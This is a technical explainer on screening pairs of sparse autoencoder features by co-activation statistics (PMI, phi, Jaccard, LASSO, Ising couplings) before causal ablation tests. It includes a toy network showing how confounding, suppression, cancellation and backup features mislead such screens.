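# Co-activation statistics as a screen before causal tests of relations between sparse autoencoder features

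## Features, co-activation and causal tests

Sparse autoencoders split a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of *features*, each active on a narrow range of text, such as Polish surnames or the end of a relative clause. To explain how the model computes something, researchers need to know which features influence which. The direct test is to switch one feature off in a running model and see what changes. But two layers with 32,768 features each give about a billion pairs to test, so researchers often run a co-activation screen first, counting which features are active on the same text, and then test only the pairs that coincide. The screen may keep pairs that coincide for some reason other than influence, and may discard pairs that rarely coincide even though one feature influences the other.

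### From activation vectors to features

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it carries a vector of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Single entries of such vectors rarely have a meaning that a person can name. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for an open set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, write the two steps as

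f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder, in the upper line, gives every feature a score: the dot product of the activation vector x with that feature's row of W_enc, plus a constant. The function σ then sets most scores to zero. What survives is the feature's activation, which is never negative. The decoder, in the lower line, multiplies each active feature's direction (its column of W_dec) by its activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices so that the sum x̂ comes close to x while few features are active. The remainder, x minus x̂, is the error term, and it need not be small. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured two public autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small research model, and found that they leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance unexplained. (Some papers, including the Gemma one, say "latent"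 where others say "feature".)

The choice of σ affects any count of coincidences because it determines when a feature is active. ReLU keeps every positive score. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. TopK keeps the k largest positive scores at each token, so whether a feature is active also depends on the scores of other features. The autoencoders in Li's main experiments keep 16 of 32,768, which gives an average firing rate (the share of tokens on which a feature is active) of about one token in 2,048. Two features firing independently at that rate would coincide about once in four million tokens. A pair that coincides fifty times in one million tokens therefore does so far more often than independence predicts, though the count alone does not show why. The Gemma dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million features, with training targets of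 10 to 150 active at a time.

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's *output*. The MLP is the sublayer of each transformer layer that transforms each token's vector separately. A transcoder's features therefore stand for steps in a computation, while an autoencoder's features describe the contents of a vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed that an earlier transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later one on the same token is its activation times a constant that does not depend on the text. This constant, the simplest case of a virtual weight, is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Two autoencoder features with an MLP between them have no such constant, because the MLP's sensitivity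 changes with its input.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features in these transcoders write to the outputs of all later MLPs. The connections between features are linear only because the researchers held the model's attention patterns and normalization fixed. They checked the resulting graphs of these connections by perturbing features in the original model, and found general agreement with some deviations.

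### Interventions

Two features co-fire, or co-activate, when both are active on the same token or, on a looser definition, somewhere in the same sequence. Counting co-activations requires only recorded activations. To intervene is to change a running model and compare the result with the normal run.

*Ablation* sets a feature's activation to zero or, in a common variant, to its average over a dataset. To set it to zero, the researcher subtracts the feature's direction, multiplied by its activation, from the model's activation vector and runs the later layers on the result. Zero ablation has no effect on a token where the feature is already inactive. *Steering* adds a multiple of the feature's direction, so it can introduce a feature into text where it never occurs naturally. *Patching* copies an activation from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation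 patching*, describe running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, and then overwriting one component with the saved value during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output moves from Rome toward Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Ablating the same component would also remove any information it carried about the language or the type of sentence.

When there are too many components to intervene on each one, researchers can estimate the effects using attribution. This method multiplies the change an intervention would make to a component by the gradient of the outcome, which gives a first-order estimate of the effect. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) computed these estimates for all features with two forward passes and one backward pass. They found the estimates accurate except in the earliest parts of the network,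 where the simple version of attribution underestimates the true effect.

A feature's importance in recorded data can differ from its effect when ablated. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ranked features by an importance score computed from recorded data, then ablated them while Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after their main analysis, so it does not show how common such differences are.

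### What "related" can mean

Different relations between features need different tests. One such relation is a *causal edge*, which exists when ablating a feature in an earlier layer changes the activation of a feature in a later layer by more than a stated threshold. The edge has a direction, and it may run through intermediate components, because a plain ablation lets every later part of the model change in response. Li zeroed single features in five pairs of TopK autoencoders on neighboring layers, and in 74% to 89% of cases the set of active features one layer later changed. But only 16 features can be active per token, so at most 32 of the 32,768 later features can differ at that token between the runs with and without the ablation (16 active before and 16 others active after), and the rest stay at zero.

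Two features in the same layer can instead have a *joint effect* on the model's output. If E(i) is the effect of ablating feature i, then

joint effect = E(i and j together) − E(i) − E(j)

A sum of zero means that the two effects add. The sum is positive when each feature compensates for the loss of the other, and negative when the output depends on both, because removing one already does the damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of compensation, though between attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) rather than dictionary features. In GPT-2-small, three heads help to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The model's preference for the right name starts at 2.57, and ablating all three heads lowers it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as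 the sum of the single effects.

The known joint effects of autoencoder features are mostly milder. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, removed random subsets of them, and fitted models to predict the output. A model that only added up the features' individual effects ranked unseen subsets with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding terms for pairs raised this to 0.996 and helped in all 18 combinations of model and task. The experiment only included features that were active together, so the result doesn't apply to pairs that a co-activation screen would discard.

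Finally, two features may merely *respond to the same text*. A feature for legal vocabulary and one for long sentences will both be active in contracts, even if neither affects the other or combines with it in the output. Features in the same dictionary cannot have a causal edge between them at a single token, because their activations are all computed from the same vector before any ablation takes effect. The encoder determines where a feature fires, and the decoder determines what it adds. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes these as distinct operations, reading and writing. Co-activation depends only on reading, so it measures shared response directly and is evidence for a causal edge or a joint effect only to the extent that those tend to accompany shared response.

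### Scoring all pairs, testing a few

In the first stage of the procedure, the researcher records all feature activations on a body of text, computes a co-activation score for every pair of features, and keeps the pairs above a cutoff. In the second stage, the researcher runs interventions on those pairs.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used co-activation to choose groups of features to ablate in Gemma 2 2B. From each layer's 16,384 features, they took those among the five most active at any token of a prompt. They linked features in neighboring layers whose activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9, dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text, and ablated each connected group that remained. The correlation test is easier to pass on a short prompt than it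 looks, because two features that fire only on the same single token correlate perfectly. The ablations measured how whole groups affect the model's predictions, so they did not establish whether any single link is causal.

Researchers can judge a screen by comparing its decisions with the results of the causal test. For example, two hypothetical layers with 1,000 features each would have a million possible pairs between them.

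| | Causally related | Not causally related | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the screen | 1,200 | 8,800 (false positives) | 10,000 |
| Discarded by the screen | 800 (missed pairs) | 989,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Precision* is the share of kept pairs that are related, here 1,200 of 10,000, or 12%. *Recall* is the share of related pairs that the screen keeps, here 1,200 of 2,000, or 60%. The base rate, the share of all pairs that are related, is 0.2%, so a test on a kept pair is sixty times as likely to find a relation as a test on a pair chosen at random.

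The procedure yields only the top row. Testing the kept pairs measures the screen's precision, but estimating its recall also requires testing discarded pairs, few of which are related. In this example, a random sample of 1,000 discarded pairs would contain 0.8 related pairs on average, so it would quite often contain none, even though the screen has discarded two fifths of all related pairs.

### Unrelated under a stated test

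The columns of the table depend as much on how the researcher tests as on the model. "Causally unrelated" always means unrelated at a given threshold, on given inputs and under a given intervention.

Li's interventions change the later layer's set of active features in 74% to 89% of cases when they remove a feature, but in only 19% to 25% when they shrink its activation by a tenth. A threshold on activations will pick out different edges from a threshold on the underlying scores, because in a TopK autoencoder a feature that enters or leaves the active set jumps between zero and a sizeable activation. At the median, such a feature's activation moves 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as its score.

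The result of a causal test also depends on the inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a patching experiment on a single prompt, in which a feature for Polish surnames drives a later feature. On other prompts, English surnames might drive the later feature too, or the Polish feature might fire without affecting it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of inputs on a larger scale, using connections between attention heads and MLPs. The study kept one copying task fixed, varied how common the copied tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits (sets of connections that carry out the task) from five models. The circuits differed between frequency bands, and also between repeated runs on the same band. Yet a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. A connection missing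 from one circuit may therefore still contribute to the task, or be interchangeable with one that does.

The type of intervention can reverse the result of a causal test. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that is active if either A or B is. Spoiling A alone in a normal run has no effect on C, because B is enough to activate it, but restoring A alone in a spoiled run brings C back. If C needs both A and B, only the spoiling test shows that A matters. Results for real circuits also depend on the intervention. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for a docstring task by swapping in activations from an altered prompt. Under mean ablation, two of these circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the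 reference distribution among the choices that experimenters often leave implicit.

The definition of a causal edge affects the screen's precision and recall. Suppose the researcher in the invented example raises the threshold for an edge, so that only 500 of the 2,000 related pairs still qualify, and 400 of those are among the same 10,000 pairs the screen kept before. Precision falls from 12% to 4%, and recall rises from 60% to 80%.

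## How co-activation statistics are computed and thresholded

A co-activation screen starts with counting. At each token, the researcher stores only the indices of the active features, so if 100 features in a dictionary of 131,000 are active, the researcher stores 100 numbers.

### Building the count matrix

From these lists, a program counts the tokens on which each feature i is active (n_i) and the tokens on which each pair of features i and j is active together (n_ij). A token with 100 active features contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so a billion such tokens require about five trillion additions. For pairs that run between two layers, with 100 active features in each, a token contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. This work grows with the square of the number of active features and hardly depends on the size of the dictionary, but the memory needed does depend on it. A dictionary of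 131,000 features has 8.6 billion pairs, which take 34 gigabytes at four bytes per count, and a million features have 500 billion pairs, which take two terabytes. A sparse matrix stores only pairs that have been active together at least once, so it takes much less space if most pairs never are.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes the co-activation matrix as ZᵀZ, where Z has one row per input and one column per feature. If Z holds only ones and zeros, the entries of ZᵀZ are the counts n_ij. If Z holds the activations themselves, each co-activation is weighted by the product of the two activations, so a few strong ones can outweigh many weak ones.

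The researcher also has to decide when a feature is active and when two features are active together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who studied co-occurrence in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, ignored GPT-2 activations below 1.5 to reduce noise. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used a threshold of 1 and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A feature that fires on each token independently with probability 1 in 10,000 is active in about 2.5% of such blocks, so co-occurrences accumulate much faster when counted by block than by token. But two features can share many blocks without ever firing on the same token, so block counts are closer to a measure of common subject matter.

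Special tokens can also distort the counts. Clarke and colleagues found strong co-occurrence on Gemma's beginning-of-sequence token and excluded it from the Gemma counts, along with the padding and end-of-sequence tokens.

### What chance predicts

If two features fire independently, with firing rates p_i and p_j, the expected number of coincidences in N tokens is

E_ij = N p_i p_j

If two features fire independently, each on one token in 100,000, they are expected to fire together 0.1 times in a billion tokens. The probability that they never do is e^−0.1, or 90%, so a count of zero is almost no evidence about their relation. If each fires on one token in 1,000, the expected count is 1,000, and a count of zero is overwhelming evidence that they fire together less often than independent features would on this text. A count of zero starts to be informative when the expected count is about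 three, because independent features then produce it 5% of the time. Reaching that expected count for the rarer pair would take 30 billion tokens.

A few co-activations can be informative even for rare features. If two independent features are expected to co-activate 0.1 times, they will do so at least once in 9.5% of cases, but three or more times in only about one case in 6,500.

These probabilities treat tokens as independent draws, but tokens in real text are not independent. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) measures this dependence by taking the rate at which a feature is active in both of two adjacent chunks of one document and subtracting the same rate for chunks of equal length from different documents. A positive difference means the feature's firings cluster within documents. If two such features coincide thirty times in one long contract and nowhere else, that is closer to one piece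 of evidence than to thirty. Counting the documents in which features coincide, instead of the tokens, is a crude but effective way to avoid this overcounting.

### Scores for a pair

Raw counts mostly reflect how often features fire, so researchers convert them into scores. Four common ones are

PMI = log₂( N n_ij / (n_i n_j) )

φ = (m₁₁ m₀₀ − m₁₀ m₀₁) / √( n_i (N − n_i) n_j (N − n_j) )

Jaccard = n_ij / (n_i + n_j − n_ij)

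r = Σ (z_i − z̄_i)(z_j − z̄_j) / √( Σ (z_i − z̄_i)² · Σ (z_j − z̄_j)² )

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count. In the phi coefficient, m₁₁ is the number of tokens on which both features are active, m₀₀ is the number on which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ are the numbers on which only one is. Jaccard overlap is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Pearson correlation, r, uses the activations z at each token and their means z̄. Phi is the same correlation computed after replacing each activation with one if the feature is active and zero if it is not. Li and colleagues also define the overlap coefficient, which is n_ij divided by the smaller of n_i and n_j.

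The scores differ most when firing rates differ. The table shows five hypothetical feature pairs over a billion tokens, where a "rare" feature fires 10,000 times and a "common" one fires a million times.

| Pair | Observed count | Expected count | PMI (bits) | φ | Jaccard | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, rare | 1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.00009 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Common, common | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
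| Rare, common | 10,000 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Common, common | 0 | 1,000 | −∞ | −0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare, rare | 0 | 0.1 | −∞ | −0.00001 | 0 | 0 |

PMI favors rare features. A single chance co-activation of two rare features can give the same 3.3 bits as 9,000 more co-activations than expected between two common ones. The maximum PMI is also higher for rare features. Two features that always fire together score 16.6 bits if they fire at a rate of one in 100,000, but 10 bits at one in 1,000.

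Phi and Jaccard equal 1 when two features fire on exactly the same tokens, however often they fire, but both are low when the features fire at different rates. In the third row, the rare feature never fires without the common one, as a feature for Polish surnames might never fire without one for surnames in general, yet Jaccard is only 0.01. The overlap coefficient is 1 for that pair, but it favors rare features, since a feature that fires once has an overlap of 1 with every other feature active on that token.

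All of these scores can mislead in small samples. Two features that each fire once, on the same token, have a phi, a Jaccard overlap and a Pearson correlation of 1. Pearson correlation also depends on the size of the activations, so one token with two very strong activations can dominate it. Requiring a minimum count removes the worst cases. The expected count is worth keeping next to the score because PMI and Jaccard can be identical for a pair that clearly fires together less often than chance predicts and a pair with almost no evidence either way, as in the last two rows of the table.

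Comparisons of these scores have not shown any one to be clearly best. Li and colleagues recorded about 16,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B over 50,000 documents and clustered them by five different scores. The clusters based on phi agreed best with the directions of the features' decoder vectors, although every score separated out a group for code and mathematics. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ran a smaller comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. They tested which measures could recover three groups of three features, for colors, days of the week and temperature. Conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature fires given that another does) was one of the two best measures. Pearson correlation failed, and so did the similarity of decoder vectors, which Li and colleagues had used to judge their clusters.

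Neither comparison tested causal relations. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) ran ablation checks on links inferred from correlational scores between neighboring layers of GPT-2 Small, and found that the links were often but not always causal.

Other researchers have built feature graphs for single-cell biology models from mutual information, which averages PMI over the four combinations of two features being active or inactive. Others have multiplied a co-activation score by the weight that connects the two features.

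### Choosing a cutoff among billions of pairs

If every feature in a 131,000-feature dictionary fired independently, a test at the usual 5% level would still pass about 430 million of the 8.6 billion pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the cutoff to about 6 in a trillion. Two rare features expected to fire together 0.1 times by chance would then have to do so at least eight times to pass.

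The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most qk/m, and keeps the first k pairs. Under suitable assumptions about how the tests depend on each other, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of chance findings among the kept pairs, is at most q. With q at 10% and a million pairs kept, the p-value cutoff is about 1 in 86,000.

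Corrections for multiple testing limit false positives only among pairs whose features fire independently, so they don't limit how many false positives pass because both features respond to the same text. More of these pairs pass as the amount of text grows. If two features would co-activate 1,000 times under independence, a 10% excess is about three standard deviations. With ten times as much text, the same 10% excess is ten standard deviations, so almost any shared topic eventually becomes significant.

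Researchers with a fixed testing budget can instead keep the top few partners of each feature. Keeping twenty partners for each of 131,000 features gives at most 2.6 million pairs, no matter how many features are related.

### How many features co-occur beyond chance

Clarke and colleagues compared how often two features fired on the same token with p_i p_j, the rate expected if they fired independently. They used dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and several dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The observed rates spread more widely than independence predicts, with many pairs coinciding much less often than expected and some more often. They then linked features by Jaccard overlap, using a binary search to find a cutoff at which the largest connected group had no more than 200 members. Most features ended up alone, and a small fraction formed clusters. Wider dictionaries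 had fewer and smaller clusters.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that most features are independent, but their graph shows only that most are isolated. A feature is isolated when its highest Jaccard overlap falls below a cutoff that depends on the size of the largest cluster, and it can still co-occur with others far more than chance predicts. The decline with width may also come partly from lower counts. The wider GPT-2 dictionaries have around 30 active features per token, so at 49,152 features the average firing rate is about one in 1,600. In the two million tokens used to measure activity per token, two features firing at that rate would coincide by chance only 0.8 times.

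The clusters often make sense. One in GPT-2 Small has a feature for each day of the week, plus an eighth that activates with them when the word has no space in front of it. But some clusters lack obvious members, even though the dictionaries contain them. A cluster for number words in Gemma covers "two" to "ten" but omits the feature for "one", and a cluster for months in GPT-2 is missing the feature for May. A screen with this cutoff would exclude these features from causal tests with the rest of their cluster.

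### Direct and indirect correlation

Suppose one feature fires on legal text and 50 narrower features each fire more often when it does. The 50 features then form 1,225 correlated pairs, even if each depends only on the topic. All the scores above would rank many of these pairs highly.

A conditional measure shows whether one feature still predicts another once the remaining features are known. If two features each correlate 0.6 with a topic and have no other connection, they correlate 0.36 with each other, but their correlation is zero after adjusting for the topic. If the variables are jointly normal, two of them are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverse covariance matrix is zero.

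Inverting a matrix for 131,000 features is expensive and needs a great deal of data. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* introduced a cheaper way to find the zeros, one variable at a time. For feature j, the method picks coefficients β that minimize

Σ ( z_j − Σ_k β_k z_k )² + λ Σ_k |β_k|

where the outer sum runs over samples and k over the other features. The penalty λ sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are j's neighbors in the graph. The method is nodewise LASSO, after the name of the penalized regression.

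Even this is slow with 131,000 possible neighbors, so researchers often screen by plain correlation first. *Sure Screening for Gaussian Graphical Models* (2014) selects each variable's candidate neighbors by thresholding its correlations with all the others. *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs from Partial Orderings* (2024) treats such a screen and the LASSO as two extremes, because the screen adjusts for no other variable and the LASSO adjusts for all of them. The LASSO can leave fewer candidates to examine, but it takes more computation.

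Adjusting for other features can make a causal screen miss indirect effects. If feature A affects B only through a feature M in a layer between them, then A adds nothing to the prediction of B once M is known. Ablating A still changes B, so the pair is a causal edge, but a conditional measure that includes M would discard it along with the pairs that merely share a topic.

### A LASSO pilot on Gemma 2 27B

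A pilot study applied nodewise LASSO to a dictionary of 131,000 features at layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, using text from the web corpus FineWeb, with an average of 134 active features per token. It used 200 activation samples per feature. A pre-screen computed correlations between features, applied the Fisher z-transformation so they could be tested for significance, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and kept the strongest candidates for each feature. The study then used LASSO to select each feature's neighbors from its candidates, and kept an edge between two features only if each was selected as a neighbor of the other.

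The experimenter repeated this procedure on 30 random samples. Each repeat had a matching null run, in which shuffling every feature's activations separately destroyed any real dependence between features. The table shows how many edges appeared in at least a given number of repeats.

| Repeats with the edge | Edges observed | Edges expected from the null | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
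| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

By this estimate, a single run is therefore almost worthless, while requiring a second appearance removes nearly all the chance edges. The first two rows are not quite consistent, though. Edges seen at least twice are also counted in the first row, so if about 55,000 of them are genuine, that row can contain at most 150,000 chance edges, well below the estimated 196,273. The shuffled data probably produce more one-off edges than the real data do, which would make the 96% too high. The estimates are also rough because each repeat has only one null run.

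The 302 edges found in all 30 repeats connect 227 features. After removing many tiny groups, mostly of near-duplicate features, the experimenter found small groups for possessive pronouns, forms of "to be" and phrases such as "has been", and one mixed group of 98 features. Requiring an edge to appear in all 30 repeats favors very regular grammatical patterns. The graph only covers pairs that passed the correlation screen, so it excludes pairs whose dependence appears only after adjusting for other features.

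*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* reports results from a similar method whose first screen is based on where features are active. It covers Gemma dictionaries on FineWeb and on WMDP-bio, a dataset about hazardous biology. The graphs were stable under resampling and partly shared between the two datasets, and neither raw activation correlation nor decoder similarity explained them well. A conditional screen would therefore send a noticeably different set of pairs to the causal test than a correlation screen would, but resampling can't show which set contains more causal relations. Because the pilot's graph lies within a single layer, it could at most help find joint effects, not causal edges.

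### Ising couplings

Feature activations are mostly zero and never negative, which is far from a normal distribution. Bhalla and colleagues therefore discard the magnitudes and fit a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature has a state s_i, +1 if active and −1 if not, and the probability of a whole pattern of states is

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i )

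The field h_i accounts for how often feature i fires by itself. The coupling J_ij describes how i and j depend on each other when the states of all other features are held fixed. From the formula it follows that

log[ p(s_i = +1 | others) / p(s_i = −1 | others) ] = 2h_i + 2 Σ_j J_ij s_j

Switching feature j from inactive to active therefore raises the log-odds of feature i by 4J_ij. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about seven, and a coupling of zero means j makes no difference once the other features are known. A feature that fires almost everywhere gets a large field and weak couplings, so it doesn't link to every other feature as it would in a table of raw counts.

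Computing the exact probability would require summing over all 2^n possible patterns of n features. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximize the pseudo-likelihood, the product of each feature's conditional probability given the others. This amounts to fitting one logistic regression per feature, much as nodewise LASSO uses one linear regression for each. They then group features by the absolute size of their couplings.

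In a test on artificial data that mixed 48 known shapes, such as circles and spheres, Ising couplings grouped the features of 512-feature autoencoders by shape most cleanly when about 8 to 16 features were active at a time. In the nine-feature comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated colors, days and temperatures best. Conditional co-activation takes far less computation, so this small test gives little reason to prefer the Ising model for a first pass over a large dictionary.

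The mathematical guarantee behind the couplings also depends on a condition that some autoencoders don't meet. A zero coupling corresponds exactly to conditional independence only if every pattern of active and inactive features has some probability of occurring. In a TopK autoencoder that always keeps 64 features, patterns with any other number of active features are impossible. The Llama dictionary in the main discovery experiment used BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, so the number per token can vary.

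The Ising model adds the sign of the coupling. Features that divide up a concept, such as one for Monday and one for Tuesday, rarely fire together and get a negative coupling. Bhalla and colleagues group features by the absolute size of the coupling, so these pairs stay in the graph, whereas a screen for high co-activation drops them. Sample size is still a limit. If two features each fire on one token in 100,000, even a billion tokens are too few to distinguish a strongly negative coupling from none.

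## What co-firing can and cannot rule out, shown on a small network

More text makes co-activation counts more precise, but even exact counts do not determine which features influence which. We can show why with a small invented network, because we can calculate the result of every ablation from its formulas.

The network processes 1,000 tokens, passes no information between them, and has activations of only 0 or 1. In an early layer, features A and B each fire on 100 tokens and share 90 of them, so their phi coefficient is 0.89. A third early feature, C, fires on 150 tokens. These include all 100 on which A fires and none of the 10 on which B fires without A. Three later features depend on A and C alone:

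P = A

Q = ReLU(1 − 2A)

S = min(1, A + C)

P copies A. Q is on exactly when A is off. S is on when at least one of A and C is on. Nothing depends on B.

| Pair | Tokens with both active | Expected by chance | φ | Result of ablating the early feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, P | 100 | 10 | 1.00 | P falls on 100 tokens |
| B, P | 90 | 10 | 0.89 | no change |
| C, P | 100 | 15 | 0.79 | no change |
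| A, Q | 0 | 90 | −1.00 | Q rises on 100 tokens |
| B, Q | 10 | 90 | −0.89 | no change |
| C, Q | 50 | 135 | −0.79 | no change |
| A, S | 100 | 15 | 0.79 | no change |
| B, S | 90 | 15 | 0.70 | no change |
| C, S | 150 | 22.5 | 1.00 | S falls on 50 tokens |

A screen with a cutoff of 0.5 on phi keeps the six pairs that involve P or S. Only two of the six are causal edges, so the screen's precision is 33%. It drops the edge from A to Q, so its recall is 67%.

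### A shared cause

B and P co-fire nine times as often as they would if they were independent, yet ablating B does not change P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains that a correlation between two events suggests that one causes the other or that both have an earlier common cause. P cannot cause B because it is in a later layer, and B has no influence on P in the formulas. That leaves a common cause, known in causal inference as a confounder. The same text switches on both A and B, and A switches on P.

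Because of confounding, observing B at zero is different from setting it to zero. P fires on 10 of the 900 tokens where B is off, or 1.1%. If a researcher sets B to zero everywhere, P still fires on 100 of the 1,000 tokens, or 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that an observed value carries information about the variable's causes and their other effects, whereas an intervention overrides those causes. When B is off without intervention, A is usually off too, but setting B to zero doesn't change A.

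A conditional score that adjusts for A would discard this pair, but only if the dictionary contains a feature for A. If it doesn't, and the information about A is in the autoencoder's error term, B can still predict P even after the score adjusts for every available feature. Recording activations only as on or off can cause the same problem. If A had graded activations, and both B and P fired mainly when A was strong, B would still help predict P after the score adjusted only for whether A was on.

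### Suppression and cancellation

A and Q never co-fire because A keeps Q off. A screen for high co-activation drops the pair, even though its phi is −1, the strongest negative association possible. A screen that also kept strongly negative scores would catch the pair, but only because A and Q would be expected to co-fire 90 times by chance, far more than rare features would.

One feature can also affect another when their co-activation score is exactly zero. Suppose another later feature, R, fires on 100 tokens. On 10 of them, A and some other early feature together switch it on. On the other 90, A is off and something else switches R on. A and R then co-fire on 10 tokens, as many as chance predicts, so phi and PMI are both zero. Yet ablating A switches R off on all 10. The scores are zero because R's other cause tends to fire when A is off, which offsets A's positive effect in the counts.

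Many methods that infer causes from correlations rule out such cancellation by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the causal graph requires it. In linear models, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so a smooth prior over the parameters gives them zero probability. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) nevertheless describes cancelling paths as a long-standing obstacle in practice. The measure-zero result offers little protection for a screen, because a pair can fall below the cutoff even when the two influences cancel only roughly.

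When two causal paths cancel each other, ablation misses the effect as well. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives an example from Hesslow. Birth control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) works through a linear version of this structure. With X as the source, M as the intermediate variable, T as the target and two independent noise terms, it is

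M = αX + ε₁

T = βM − αβX + ε₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives T = βε₁ + ε₂, which does not contain X. If these were features, ablating X would therefore leave T unchanged. However, ablating X while holding M at its original value would change T by αβX. If a causal edge is defined by the effect of a plain ablation, X and T are unrelated, and a screen that discards the pair makes no error.

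For a similar reason, two edges in a row do not guarantee an edge from the first feature to the last. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolling toward a hiker makes him duck, and ducking keeps him alive, but he would also have lived if the boulder had never rolled.

### Backups

The causal test gives the wrong result for A and S. A contributes to S, and the two co-fire on 100 tokens, but C is on at all 100 and keeps S at 1 when A is ablated. A researcher would therefore wrongly count the pair as a false positive of the screen. Ablating C alone lowers S only on the 50 tokens where A is off, while ablating both A and C lowers S on all 150. On each of the 100 shared tokens, ablating both lowers S by 1 and ablating either alone lowers it by 0, so A and C have a joint effect of 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

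Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller argues that ablating components one at a time systematically misses such causes. He adds that parallel causes in neural networks usually add up, so each one can still be detected. He also notes that, as of 2024, no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) later reported connections in GPT-2 Small that behave this way. They tested each connection between attention heads and MLPs by corrupting it in a normal run and by restoring it in a corrupted run. They labeled a connection OR if only the restoring test detected it. Removing a single OR connection had little effect on the output, partly because the labeling had already selected connections that the corrupting test failed to detect. The more informative result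 is that, in the name-completion task, almost all the OR connections into a component came from components with the same function. If autoencoder features with the same function also tend to co-fire, a co-activation screen would keep many overdetermined pairs that single ablations would then wrongly reject.

A backup feature can also stay off until something removes the feature it replaces. Suppose an output W equals max(A, Q). On the 100 tokens where A fires, W is on because of A, and Q is off. Ablating A switches Q on, which keeps W on. Ablating Q alone changes nothing on these tokens. Holding both at zero switches W off, so A and Q have a joint effect of 1 on tokens where they do not co-fire.

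Gong and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2-small by measuring how much each head's ablation effect grew after the three primary heads were removed. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head with a probability of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score computed on the intact model. The probability fell to about 0.40, no better than chance, when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

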